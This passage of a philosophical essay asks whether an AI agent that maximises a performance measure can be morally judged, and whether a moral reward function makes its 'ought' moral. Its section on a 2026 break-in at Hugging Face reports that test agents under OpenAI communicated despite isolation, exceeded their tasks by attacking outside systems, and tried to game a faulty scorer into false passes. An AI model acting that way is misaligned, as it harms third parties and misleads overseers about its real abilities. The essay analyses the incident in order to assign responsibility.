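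Even if Portmore is right that every plausible moral theory can be recast as maximisation, it follows only that an agent who always does what morality requires maximises some measure. It doesn't follow that an agent that maximises some measure does what morality requires, because M_π works just as well for a theory on which taxis ought to drive at cyclists.

Brown's concession about "the good" also shows where the moral content comes from. If we define the good as what people ought to maximise, we must know what people ought to do before we can tell whether a ranking is of the good. A designer doesn't need to know this to write a performance measure.

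### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi seemed to provide a more direct route from rational choice to ethics. In 1955, he proved that under certain conditions, a ranking made on behalf of a group has to be based on a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Roughly, the conditions are:

- Each member's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The ranking for the group satisfies them too.
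- If every member is indifferent between two options, the group's ranking treats them as equally good.

The theorem then gives, apart from an added constant,

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_nu_n

where W is the score for the group, u₁ to u_n are the members' utilities, and a₁ to a_n are fixed weights. If the weights are equal, this looks like utilitarianism. A designer could then argue that a machine which serves several people rationally, and respects their preferences, has to be a utilitarian one.

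The two tenants who share a cleaning machine can show how the conditions work. Suppose each tenant's utility is the number of steps for which her room is clean. The machine can give them the equal schedule (4, 4), or toss a coin between (8, 0) and (0, 8). Each tenant expects 4 clean steps either way, so both are indifferent, and the machine's measure must treat the options as equally good:

½ M(8, 0) + ½ M(0, 8) = M(4, 4).

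If the measure favours neither tenant, M(8, 0) and M(0, 8) are equal, so both must equal M(4, 4). The sum of the utilities meets this requirement because it is 8 for all three schedules. The smaller of the two utilities does not, because it is 0 for the unequal schedules and 4 for the equal one. Harsanyi's conditions therefore rule out the smaller utility as a measure, under which equal treatment was the only rational choice.

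The economists Amartya Sen, in the 1970s, and John Weymark, in 1991, accepted the mathematics but denied that the result is utilitarianism. In the theorem, a utility function represents someone's preferences, including preferences between gambles. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, and the axioms don't guarantee that utility measures welfare.

Abel and Ho make a related point about utilities and rewards in AI. A score of 7 has no meaning by itself, because many different sets of numbers represent the same preferences. Multiplying all of the first tenant's utilities by ten leaves her preferences unchanged. But with equal weights, (8, 0) would then have a sum of 80 and (4, 4) a sum of 44, so the machine would favour her. The tenants' preferences don't determine how to compare one tenant's numbers with the other's, so somebody has to decide.

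Sen and Weymark's objection remains even if both tenants have identical preferences and use the same scale. Suppose the first few clean steps matter most to a tenant's welfare:

| Clean steps | Utility | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 |

More clean steps are better in both columns, but the totals differ. The schedules (8, 0) and (4, 4) both have a total utility of 8, but (8, 0) has a total welfare of 4 and (4, 4) has 6, so a utilitarian prefers the equal schedule. A machine that added up the tenants' utilities would be indifferent between the two, even though (4, 4) produces 50% more welfare.

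Harsanyi's defenders can reply that these tenants' preferences are odd. Each tenant is indifferent between 4 clean steps for certain and an even chance of 8 or none, although the certain option gives her a welfare of 3 and the gamble an expected welfare of only 2. If rational people always maximised their own expected welfare, utility would measure welfare after all. But the axioms require only that a tenant's preferences be consistent, and hers are. So the designer would need a separate argument that rational people maximise their expected welfare.

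## Whether an agent that serves its purpose can be judged morally

Suppose a robot taxi takes the fast route because its performance measure favours that route, and it knocks down a cyclist on the way. The taxi has done what its company built it to do, and its choice was rational by the company's measure. Most people would still say that something went morally wrong. They might mean that the outcome was bad, that the taxi acted wrongly, that its motive or character was bad, or that someone is to blame. Philosophers who disagree about whether machines are moral agents often have different judgements from this list in mind.

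### Four moral judgements

| Judgement | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The outcome was bad | Someone whom it harmed, or something valuable that it damaged |
| The act was wrong | An agent with alternatives, and a moral standard that applies to its choice |
| The motive or character was bad | Reasons on which the agent acted, or a lasting tendency to act on such reasons |
| Someone is to blame | Someone who had enough control, knowledge and freedom to answer for what happened |

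A bad outcome, a wrong act, a bad motive and blame can each occur without some of the others. A landslide that buries a village is a terrible outcome, although nobody acted. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has acted wrongly, although no harm came of it. A nephew who visits his aunt in hospital only to stay in her will does nothing wrong by visiting, but his motive is bad. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle has arguably done the wrong thing, but she isn't to blame for it.

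Blame requires the most. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts share three conditions. The person must have had some control over what happened, been able to know and consider the possible consequences, and chosen freely. The nurse does not meet the second condition. The pharmacist may meet all three, so the person to blame need not be the one who gave the injection.

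The outcome of the taxi's trip was plainly bad, since the cyclist's injuries would hurt just as much no matter what had hit her. The disagreement is about the other three judgements.

### Floridi and Sanders on morality without minds

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, as long as it is an agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil. They define an agent as something that responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without a prompt, and can change the rules that govern those changes.

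Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, their term for the set of features an observer uses to describe it. Suppose the taxi learns to brake earlier in the rain. If we describe only its driving, the taxi has changed its rules. If we also describe the learning program, the taxi has followed that same program throughout, so its rules have not changed. The taxi is therefore an agent only under the first description.

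Floridi and Sanders also suggest judging an agent by a threshold that the observer sets on the features in the description. The agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. For the taxi, the threshold could be a minimum gap of 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist.

Taken literally, this is very harsh. Suppose a careful taxi passes too close on average once in every 10,000 passes, and the passes are independent. The chance that it is still good after n passes is 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent after 10,000 passes and less than 1 per cent after 50,000. Nearly every taxi that worked long enough would be evil, including taxis that drove better than any human. A limit on the rate of close passes would avoid this result.

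Even with a limit on the rate, someone would have to choose the threshold, and a burglar could set his robot's threshold at 100 ounces of silver a night. Meeting a threshold, like doing well on a performance measure, shows moral goodness only if the standard is a moral one.

Floridi and Sanders think people can hold artificial agents accountable by modifying or deleting them, but they don't claim that the taxi can be blamed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compare artificial agents to dogs. We train or correct dogs without holding them morally responsible, whether a search-and-rescue dog saves a life or another dog wrecks a sofa.

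Critics object that judging machines morally draws attention away from the people who build and use them. Floridi and Sanders see this as an advantage, because people who insist on finding a human culprit may blame someone who doesn't deserve it. Both dangers are real. Identifying a machine as the source of harm doesn't stop anyone from asking which people were responsible, but those people might prefer the inquiry to end with the machine.

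Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, recommend treating the definition as stipulative, meaning that it fixes how a term will be used rather than reporting what people already mean by it. This seems right, and it removes much of the dispute. Engineers have good reason to want a word for machines that can do harm or good. But if "moral agent" means only this, calling the taxi a moral agent doesn't settle whether it can act wrongly in the sense that a human driver can.

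### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor makes finer distinctions. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, restates a classification that he first published in 2006:

- Ethical-impact agents do things that have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is the robotic camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the demand for slave boys to ride the camels.
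- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine that gives out the right amount of money is one.
- Explicit ethical agents can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict.
- Full ethical agents can also often justify their judgements, and have features such as consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult human beings are the standard example.

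A machine can also be unethical in the weaker senses. Moor mentions computers that stored years as two digits, which did no harm until 2000. He also mentions a personal computer that a virus has set up to send spam, and says it has a built-in vice.

All robot taxis are ethical-impact agents, because they can injure people or take them to hospital. One that always brakes for an obstacle is also an implicit ethical agent. To be an explicit ethical agent, it would have to consider its duties to its passenger and to a cyclist, and decide sensibly in unfamiliar cases. Better optimisation alone doesn't move a machine from one of these categories to the next, since a burglar's robot could calculate expected scores very well without processing any ethical information.

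Moor wants researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents, and answers several objections to the idea that a machine could be one. A chess program isn't conscious, but it can play chess because it receives the right information and processes it well, and he sees no reason why ethics should be different. He argues that people need free will to resist temptation and self-interest, but that engineers could build robots that aren't tempted. If such a robot went wrong, its owners could hold it causally responsible and repair it.

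The comparison with chess supports the claim that a machine could choose the right act. But a chess move is equally good regardless of who plays it or why, while the nephew's visit to his aunt shows that we also judge people by their motives. If a robot always chose correctly, we would have no grounds for calling its acts wrong, but we could still ask whether it deserved credit for them. Similarly, repairing a machine is different from blaming it.

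Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects that Moor's weaker ethical agents are not agents at all. If "agent" means something that acts as people do, he may be right, and Russell and Norvig's textbook uses the word far too broadly. But whatever we call them, a cash machine and an explicit ethical agent would still differ, and the difference matters in practice. Moor imagines robots that distribute aid after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina and have to decide whom to help first. Officials could compare their decisions with those of good human judges and assess the robots' justifications, a test that nobody could apply to a cash machine.

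### Johnson on intention and design

Deborah Johnson, who works on the ethics of technology, thinks both sides of this debate have missed something. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She takes the standard account of action to have five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal mental state, made up of beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
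2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect is on someone who can be helped or harmed.

A computer can meet the last four conditions. The taxi's internal states cause it to turn its wheels, and this can injure a cyclist. Johnson thinks computers fail the first condition because they don't have mental states and, above all, can't form an intention to act. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary, but only John shoots her. On Johnson's view, the difference is that John freely formed an intention to act.

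Some defenders of machine agency reply that learning systems can be unpredictable too. Johnson answers that we cannot know whether this resembles human freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious. But if we cannot know that, we also cannot know that computers will *never* be moral agents, as she claims. Many philosophers also think that people can be free even if prior causes fully determine their choices, and they will doubt that moral agency depends on anything mysterious.

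Johnson's positive claim doesn't depend on settling what freedom is. She describes a landmine that kills a child years after a war. The mine has no intentions, but unlike a landslide, it exists because someone designed it to explode under anyone's weight, and soldiers put it in the field. None of them intended to kill this child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson concludes that the designer, the artefact and the user act together, and that we should evaluate all three.

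### Feeling and acting for the right reasons

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that moral agents must be sentient, meaning able to feel. She compares algorithms to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. She argues that an agent has to know what pain is like to understand what it means to hurt someone. In her view, a machine that feels nothing can only treat values as items on a list with numbers attached. It can't care about anything, so it can't act for moral reasons or be accountable for what it does.

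This argument affects judgements of motive and blame more than judgements of outcome. The cyclist's pain is bad even if the taxi can't understand it. But if Véliz is right, it makes no sense to accuse the taxi of callousness, because callousness means not caring when one could have.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, defends the opposite view, that an artificial agent could in principle be a moral agent without being conscious. On this account, a moral agent needs autonomy, the ability to respond to moral reasons, and intentional states such as beliefs and aims. Gudmunsen argues against requiring consciousness on the grounds that people are good at recognising moral agents even though they don't know which other beings are conscious.

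There are two obvious objections. The first is that we do seem to know that other people are conscious. The second is that a concept can have conditions that its users can't check. People could tell gold from brass long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, but atomic number is still what makes something gold. Gudmunsen responds by restricting the argument to non-human beings, whose consciousness is much harder to establish. This helps with the first objection but less with the second, since people have had little practice in recognising non-human moral agents and may not be good at it. Companies are not clearly a better example, because although people hold them responsible without supposing that a company feels anything, companies have employees and directors who do feel things.

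Even so, Gudmunsen concluded that no artificial agent was yet a moral agent. A system that simply defers to the moral judgements of others isn't responsible for the result, and designed systems generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires. Gudmunsen thinks artificial agents that evolve instead of following a design are the most promising candidates. So someone who rejects Véliz's condition can still deny that the taxi is to blame.

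Writing about autonomous weapons in 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that acting for the right reasons matters even when the act itself looks correct. They imagine a racist who joins the army because he longs to kill people of the enemy's ethnic group. His country is fighting a just war and he obeys all the laws of war, but many people would still find it disturbing to send him to fight. They argue that an autonomous weapon is like him in that it also kills without acting for the reasons that could justify the killing.

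John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that motives bear on the worth of the person and not on whether the act was right, so someone who saves a drowning stranger in the hope of a reward has still done the right thing. Such a rescue is not fitting in Knoks and Slavkovik's sense, because a fitting response gets things right, including the reason for acting. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, but someone who gives the same amount because most of the doctors have brown eyes doesn't, although the money helps just as much.

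Purves and his co-authors therefore need to show that an unfitting response can make the act itself objectionable. Their case is strongest for killing, where we may owe it to the victim that somebody took the reasons against it seriously. It is weaker for a driverless taxi, because a passenger who gets safely to hospital has little to complain about if the car didn't take her there out of kindness.

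The same issue arises with praise. In 2000, Colin Allen and colleagues proposed that the ultimate aim in building an artificial moral agent should be to make it morally praiseworthy. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, points out that a praiseworthy agent follows moral rules because it endorses them, not because it fears punishment or because its makers hard-wired good conduct into it. It must be able to reflect on its own beliefs and aims, and it must have been able to act differently.

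An agent like that could also examine the rules it was supposed to follow, find them incomplete or inconsistent, and stop following them. So designers may have to choose between a machine that reliably behaves well, which most buyers of robot taxis would prefer, and one that could deserve praise for behaving well.

Praise may not require the ability to do otherwise. A woman too kind to torture anyone seems more admirable for being unable to do it. Podschwadek could reply that she came to her values by reflecting on them, whereas the taxi's makers installed its rules. But that reply depends more on the origin of her values, as Gudmunsen's argument about autonomy does, than on her ability to act differently.

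### The executioner of Paris

Someone who says the taxi "did what it was for" could be offering any of three defences. In a justification, the speaker denies that the act was wrong. In an excuse, the speaker admits that it was wrong but denies that the agent is to blame. In an exemption, the speaker denies that the agent is the kind of thing anyone can blame.

People use a similar defence when they say they were only doing their job. The political philosopher Arthur Applbaum examined it in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) through the case of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Sanson served the king before the French Revolution, beheaded him in January 1793, and later executed revolutionaries, including Danton and Robespierre. He was good at his job under every government. Applbaum asks whether Sanson's role could justify what he did, partly because lawyers and other professionals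 use their roles to defend acts that would normally be wrong.

One defence redescribes the act. Just as a surgeon operates on people rather than stabbing them, perhaps an executioner carries out sentences rather than killing. Applbaum answers that the old description still applies, because the prisoner has died at someone's hands. The surgeon's act is easier to defend because the patient has agreed to it and expects to benefit, not because it is called "operating".

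A better defence appeals to the division of labour. Judges decide who is guilty, and the law could hardly function if officials carried out only the decisions they agreed with. This can justify a bailiff who enforces a judgment he thinks slightly unfair, but it depends on the courts being reasonably just. From June 1794, the Revolutionary Tribunal tried people without defence counsel, and an executioner who knew this had much less reason to trust its verdicts. A role can only pass on a justification that its institution already has, and this applies to the good assassin's role too.

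Sanson's role might still partly excuse him, though it does not make the executions right. He came from a family of executioners, at a time when their sons had little chance of any other trade, and refusing to work during the Terror would have been dangerous.

All of this assumes things about Sanson that aren't true of a typical designed agent:

- He knew what death was and what he was doing to the prisoners.
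- He could form his own opinion of the tribunal.
- He could refuse, though perhaps at a terrible price.
- He had a life outside his job, so he had other commitments by which to judge it.

Johnson and Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, compare computers with people who act on behalf of others, as a lawyer acts for a client. The taxi is like the lawyer in that it serves someone else's interests. But a lawyer has values of her own, and can decide that a client has asked too much of her. Professional detachment means that a person sets some of her own judgements aside, and the taxi has no judgements of its own to set aside.

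In this respect, the taxi is closer to the guillotine than to Sanson, the executioner. The guillotine also served its purpose, but nobody offers this as an excuse because nobody blames the guillotine. Serving a purpose does not justify what either machine does, because the purpose can be a bad one. It may exempt the machine from moral judgment, but whoever chose the purpose still has to defend it.

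An AI agent that can recognise an instruction as wrong and decline it is more like Sanson than a taxi is. It may lack experiences and a life outside its task, but it has something like the ability to refuse. If it follows the instruction anyway, its purpose doesn't fully explain what it did, because it could have done something else.

Automation can remove the person who might have refused to carry out a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how governments have handed decisions about loans, benefits and speeding fines to software. An official could let a speeding driver off with a warning, but a speed camera works the same way whatever the driver's reason for speeding. The power to make exceptions and the responsibility for the decisions have moved from the officials who meet the public to the managers and computer experts who turn policies into programs.

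### Where the responsibility goes

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that with some machines the responsibility goes nowhere. His argument for a "responsibility gap" is roughly this:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control it or at least predict it.
2. As machines learn and become more complex, people become less able to do either.
3. Therefore there will be more and more behaviour for which we can't fairly hold anyone responsible.

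Johnson considers a case of this kind, a program that breaks into computers across the internet and learns better ways to do it. Eventually, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She doesn't think this excuses them, because people who launch a program they don't fully understand are taking a risk and should be careful about what they release.

The earlier taxi example supports her. The fast route had two chances in a million of a crash, and the slow route had one. If the company runs five million trips a year, it should expect about ten crashes on the fast route and five on the slow one. Nobody can predict which trips will end in a crash, or control the car when one does, but the company knows that choosing the fast route will cause about five more crashes a year. It can't claim ignorance, so it has to defend the choice.

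Matthias's argument works better for harms that nobody could have expected even in general terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an early experiment with a "worm", a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The programmer released it on the internet, and it spread far faster than he had expected. Because such programs were new, he arguably wasn't negligent. That excuse would not work today, because everyone in the field knows what worms can do. Such responsibility gaps shrink as people gain experience with a technology, though new technologies may create others.

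*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, examines whether an agent that changes its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. Parents stop being responsible for what their children do because the children grow up and become responsible themselves. If machines can't become responsible, a designer can't pass her responsibility to them. She is not necessarily to blame for everything the machine does, however, since she may have taken every reasonable precaution.

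Blame is often hard to assign because too many people were involved. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The software had errors, the company had tested it poorly and exaggerated its reliability, the interface was badly designed, and nobody followed up the accident reports properly. One operator testified that she had become used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and she missed the one that mattered. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. Several people may still each have been at fault for something less than the deaths, such as a careless test or an ignored report.

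Users who trust a machine too much can also share the blame. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which had an advanced automated defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Two nearby ships had identified the plane correctly, but their captains didn't challenge the *Vincennes*, because they assumed its system had given its crew better information.

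Sometimes the designer, the company and the user have all acted reasonably and nobody is to blame, as already happens in accidents without computers. The injured person may still be owed compensation, since the law can require a company to pay for harm that wasn't its fault.

One could try to fill the gap by declaring the machine responsible. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, accepts that a society could decide to treat machines as moral agents, but she sees no good reason to build machines for which that would make sense. One practical reason to agree with her is that, if a company could shift the blame to its taxi, it could delete one copy of the software, install another and carry on as before.

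### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, based on several models, and meant to keep them apart. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in the attack.

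Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the test, and they looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The outcome was bad because intruders entered a company's systems without permission. The company's owners could complain about that whether the intruders were people, programs or both.

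Whether the agents acted wrongly depends on what an act is. A person who did the same thing would clearly have acted wrongly. Under Floridi and Sanders's definition, the agents crossed a moral threshold if that threshold forbids unauthorised break-ins. Under Johnson's, they formed no intentions, so the break-in was at most their part in something people had started. Unlike the taxi that hit the cyclist, which had no representation of a rule against what it did, these agents represented a limit and went past it, and at least one agent declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. There is therefore more reason to say that these agents acted wrongly than that the taxi did, though someone who thinks wrongdoing requires freedom or feeling will still not accept that they did.

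METR's evidence about the agents' motives came largely from their messages and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. This is good evidence of what the agents were trying to achieve, and it helps predict what similar agents will do, but it is much weaker evidence that they cared about anything. On METR's account, they showed no sign of malice towards Hugging Face. If they had been people, we would probably accuse them of indifference to the company's rights, which is a serious fault. But Véliz would say that only a being that can care can be indifferent in this sense. The 700 agents were also copies of a small number of models, so it would be a mistake to describe them as 700 bad characters.

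OpenAI was running the test to find out whether the agents could complete particular hacking tasks. The agents were pursuing a passing score, so one could say that they did what they were for, but a false pass would have hidden what OpenAI wanted to learn. The agents also believed that the scorer would check whether they had reached their answers in the intended way, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't included such a check.

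If the agents can't be blamed, that leaves the people who trained them, designed the test and ran it. METR didn't set out to judge these people, and its inquiry excluded OpenAI's own investigation and some earlier incidents during training. It matters a great deal what OpenAI's staff had learned from those incidents, because ignorance would be a much weaker excuse if they had been warned.

The evidence was also incomplete. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Their data was missing some of the agents' activity, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that METR says are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. OpenAI's own investigation was still under way.

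According to The Decoder, METR has called for fuller independent investigations of such incidents, to establish whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. If investigators found that OpenAI's training had encouraged this behaviour and that its staff could have noticed, the case for blaming the company would be strong. If nobody could have noticed, OpenAI would be more like the programmer who released the early worm. Even then, it had chosen to set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking, and it was not hard to foresee that some of them might attack the wrong target.

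## Whether a moral performance measure makes the agent's "ought" moral

An engineer who reads about the break-in at Hugging Face might conclude that the agents' score left something out. If the scorer had deducted a million points for entering other people's computers, breaking in would have scored badly. She might go further and write morality into a performance measure, with deductions for injuries, lies and broken promises. By such a measure, a robot taxi ought to leave plenty of room for cyclists. Is this "ought" moral, or does it still only describe what scores well on the measure?

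Suppose the engineer means to deduct ten million points whenever the taxi hits a cyclist, but forgets the minus sign. By the measure, the taxi now ought to hit as many cyclists as it can. Her typing error has changed what the measure requires, but not what morality requires. "Ought, by this measure" therefore only describes what the measure requires, and that is still true after she corrects the sign. Even if the corrected measure matches morality, it isn't what makes hitting cyclists wrong.

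To reach a moral conclusion from the measure, she needs a second premise:

1. The measure ranks the slow route above the fast one.
2. The measure ranks these routes as morality does.
3. Therefore, morality ranks the slow route above the fast one.

The second line is a moral claim, and she can't check it by reading the program. She has to compare the program with what she knows about right and wrong.

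*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses philosophers' distinction between a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing, and a standard of rightness, which determines whether the choice is right. Staying two seconds behind the car in front is a decision procedure. It is usually a good one because it prevents collisions, but it is a bad one on an icy road. A moral performance measure is also a procedure, however much moral thought went into it.

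### Four classes of normative category

Knoks and Slavkovik want clearer criteria for calling the behaviour of a reinforcement learning agent moral. Many researchers treat moral good as one more goal to express as a reward, and pay little attention to philosophy. Knoks and Slavkovik start instead from the words people use to judge actions, which they sort into four main classes:

- Deontic categories, such as right, wrong and required, don't come in degrees, so one route can be slightly better than another but not slightly more required.
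- Evaluative categories, such as good, bad and better, do come in degrees and leave room for a neutral middle. An uneventful trip may be neither good nor bad.
- Fittingness categories, such as appropriate and justified, apply to an agent's response, including its reason for responding that way.
- Reason-related categories pick out facts that count for or against an action. A cyclist in the road ahead is a reason to slow down, and some reasons weigh more than others.

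A reason contributes to a verdict such as "right", which depends on everything relevant. Knoks and Slavkovik borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Singer, in which someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner sees a drowning child. Overall, she ought to save the child, but her promise is still a reason to go to dinner, so she should apologise to her friend afterwards.

We can explain the verdict by pointing out that the child would have died. To explain why that is a reason, we need a moral theory. A utilitarian might cite the loss of well-being and a Kantian might cite respect for the child's dignity, though both can accept the first explanation. If a machine reports only that it maximised its reward, we have neither the first explanation nor a moral theory to support it.

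### What the words apply to in a learning agent

Knoks and Slavkovik apply these categories to three parts of a reinforcement learning system.

| Part of the system | Categories that apply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An action in a particular state | Deontic, evaluative, fittingness | Charging now is the right choice |
| A policy | Deontic, evaluative, fittingness | Charging whenever the battery is low is the best policy |
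| A reward | Evaluative, reason-related | The cost of charging counts against it |

An action can be bad by its own reward and still be part of the best policy. Suppose a taxi with a low battery loses 2 points by charging, then carries two passengers for 6 points each, for a total of 10. If it carries a passenger first, it earns 6 points, then breaks down and loses 8, for a total of −2. Charging is bad locally, because its own reward is negative, but good globally. Knoks and Slavkovik would also call it right and fitting, because it belongs to the best policy. In their summary, they allow "right" and "fitting" in the local sense too, although they explain those words only by reference to the best policy.

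Rewards come in degrees, so deontic words don't suit them, and on this account neither do fittingness words. A reward of −2 could be read as a reason against charging or as an amount of badness in some respect. The choice matters when the reward is supposed to represent morality.

### A separate function for morality

Textbooks often describe a reinforcement learning agent as maximising its own reward. Knoks and Slavkovik take this literally for the sake of illustration. The reward function and the aim of maximising it then set a standard of self-interest, by which an action can be good for the agent and a policy can be rational. An agent such as a taxi probably has no interests of its own, so this is self-interest only in form, but it still shows how one function can support a whole set of normative words.

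Knoks and Slavkovik hold that morality is similar in structure to self-interest, but that the two can conflict. For example, keeping a lost wallet may be best for the finder but morally wrong. This could not happen if one reward function supplied both standards, because whatever maximised self-interest would also be morally best. They conclude that the moral standard needs its own reward function.

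They use this to criticise an experiment with Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze and can sometimes eat ghosts. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a program to play well without eating ghosts. They trained one policy on the game's usual rewards, which included 10 points for a dot and 200 for a ghost that was safe to eat. They trained another on rewards inferred from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, including a strong penalty for eating ghosts. A third component selected which policy to follow at each moment. The researchers could adjust this component to make Pac-Man spare the ghosts or score more points.

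Knoks and Slavkovik argue that the second policy's rewards mix the ordinary aims of the game with the penalty meant to be moral, so they represent neither standard. They infer that there is no principled basis for calling the policy's behaviour moral.

That inference goes too far, because people judged actions morally long before reward functions existed. An observer can judge Pac-Man by the rule "don't eat ghosts" even if the rule isn't part of the agent, just as Russell and Norvig's performance measure need not be inside the agent it evaluates. The criticism does show that adding up Pac-Man's mixed rewards can't establish whether it acted morally.

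A separate function isn't necessarily a moral one either, since a burglar could call the function that counts the silver his robot steals "morality".

### Reasons of different kinds in one number

Even a well-chosen moral function, if it returns only one number, can give the same score to conduct that breaks a promise and conduct that doesn't. Suppose a taxi on its way to collect a passenger finds an injured pedestrian and takes him to hospital. The measure awards 8 points for helping him and deducts 3 for breaking the promise to the passenger, so the total is 5. On another day, the taxi delivers some medicine, breaks no promises and also scores 5.

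The totals are equal, but the company owes someone an apology only in the first case. The total doesn't record the passenger's claim on the taxi, so a manager who sees only the 5 can't explain why the passenger is annoyed or why that annoyance is reasonable.

Knoks and Slavkovik give an example of the same problem. Smoking a cigarette is good because it gives pleasure and bad because it damages health, while going for a run is uncomfortable but healthy. If each action has only one reward, either can be good or bad in only one respect.

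A designer could record the 8 and the −3 separately and add them only when the taxi has to choose. This is worth doing because it would preserve the explanation. But Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that we can always add reasons. A promise and an injury differ in kind, and it isn't obvious that they share a unit in which one is worth three and the other eight.

### Cake or Death

*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) argues that reinforcement learning is general enough to describe an ideal ethical agent. The agent tries to maximise a single "true" ethical utility function, which it can't observe directly and has to learn about from evidence. The paper tests the idea on Stuart Armstrong's Cake or Death problem.

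The agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake cakes for people or to kill them, and it gives each possibility a probability of one half. It can bake one cake, kill three people, or ask a companion, who always knows the answer. Asking carries no penalty. If baking is ethical, baking scores 1, and if killing is ethical, killing the three people scores 3. Choosing the wrong action scores 0, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

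| Policy | Score if baking is ethical | Score if killing is ethical | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what the answer favours | 1 | 3 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 |

Abel and colleagues conclude that the agent sensibly asks its companion first. But half the time the companion will answer that killing is ethical, and the agent will then kill three people and achieve the highest score in the model. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that if the function really is the true ethical one, killing the three people in that state is morally right, best and fitting.

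The state may represent only what the agent thinks might be true. Knoks and Slavkovik allow that its designers may have meant this, or that the example is a joke. This reading makes the agent's uncertainty easier to understand, since people are sometimes uncertain about morality and asking for advice is often wise. But it doesn't make the verdict in the second state a moral truth, because the mathematics would work equally well if we replaced "ethical" with "fashionable".

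The choice of zeros is also an implicit moral judgement. The model gives killing three people when killing is wrong the same score as baking a cake when killing is ethical. Let p be the probability that killing is ethical, and suppose the agent can't ask. Baking is then worth 1 − p and killing is worth 3p, so the agent kills whenever p is above one quarter. An agent that was 70 per cent sure that baking was the ethical choice would still kill, since killing would be worth 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and baking only 0.7.

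The deduction for asking also has to be small. If it were 0.6 points, then at even odds asking first would be worth 1.4, less than the 1.5 for killing at once, and the agent would kill without asking. A 100-point penalty for wrongful killing would prevent this, because killing at once would then be worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 100 = −48.5. The designer has to know that wrongful killing is far worse than a missed cake before she can set this penalty.

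Knoks and Slavkovik also object that the winning policy is moral only incidentally, since it wins by maximising *expected* reward. This objection is weaker here because asking first earns the highest available score in both states, so it does as well as possible whichever function is true. The objection to what the function rewards is much more serious.

### Designs with different moral standards

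Designers could bring morality into a machine by adding moral points to its score, but they could also impose rules that no score can outweigh, make the machine uncertain about its objective, or train it in the norms of a social role. Each approach relies on a different idea of what the moral standard is.

| Design | What it treats as the moral standard | How an agent could comply and still do wrong |
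|---|---|---|
| Constraints | A list of rules | The list includes a bad rule or omits a good one |
| Uncertainty about the objective | What people want, or whatever the learning method counts as correct | People want something cruel, or the method misleads the machine |
| Role norms | What the role requires, by fair agreement | The role is a bad one, or the agreement was unfair |

### Rules that no score can outweigh

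A constraint removes some policies before the agent compares scores:

π* = argmax_{π ∈ C} E[ M | e, K, π ]

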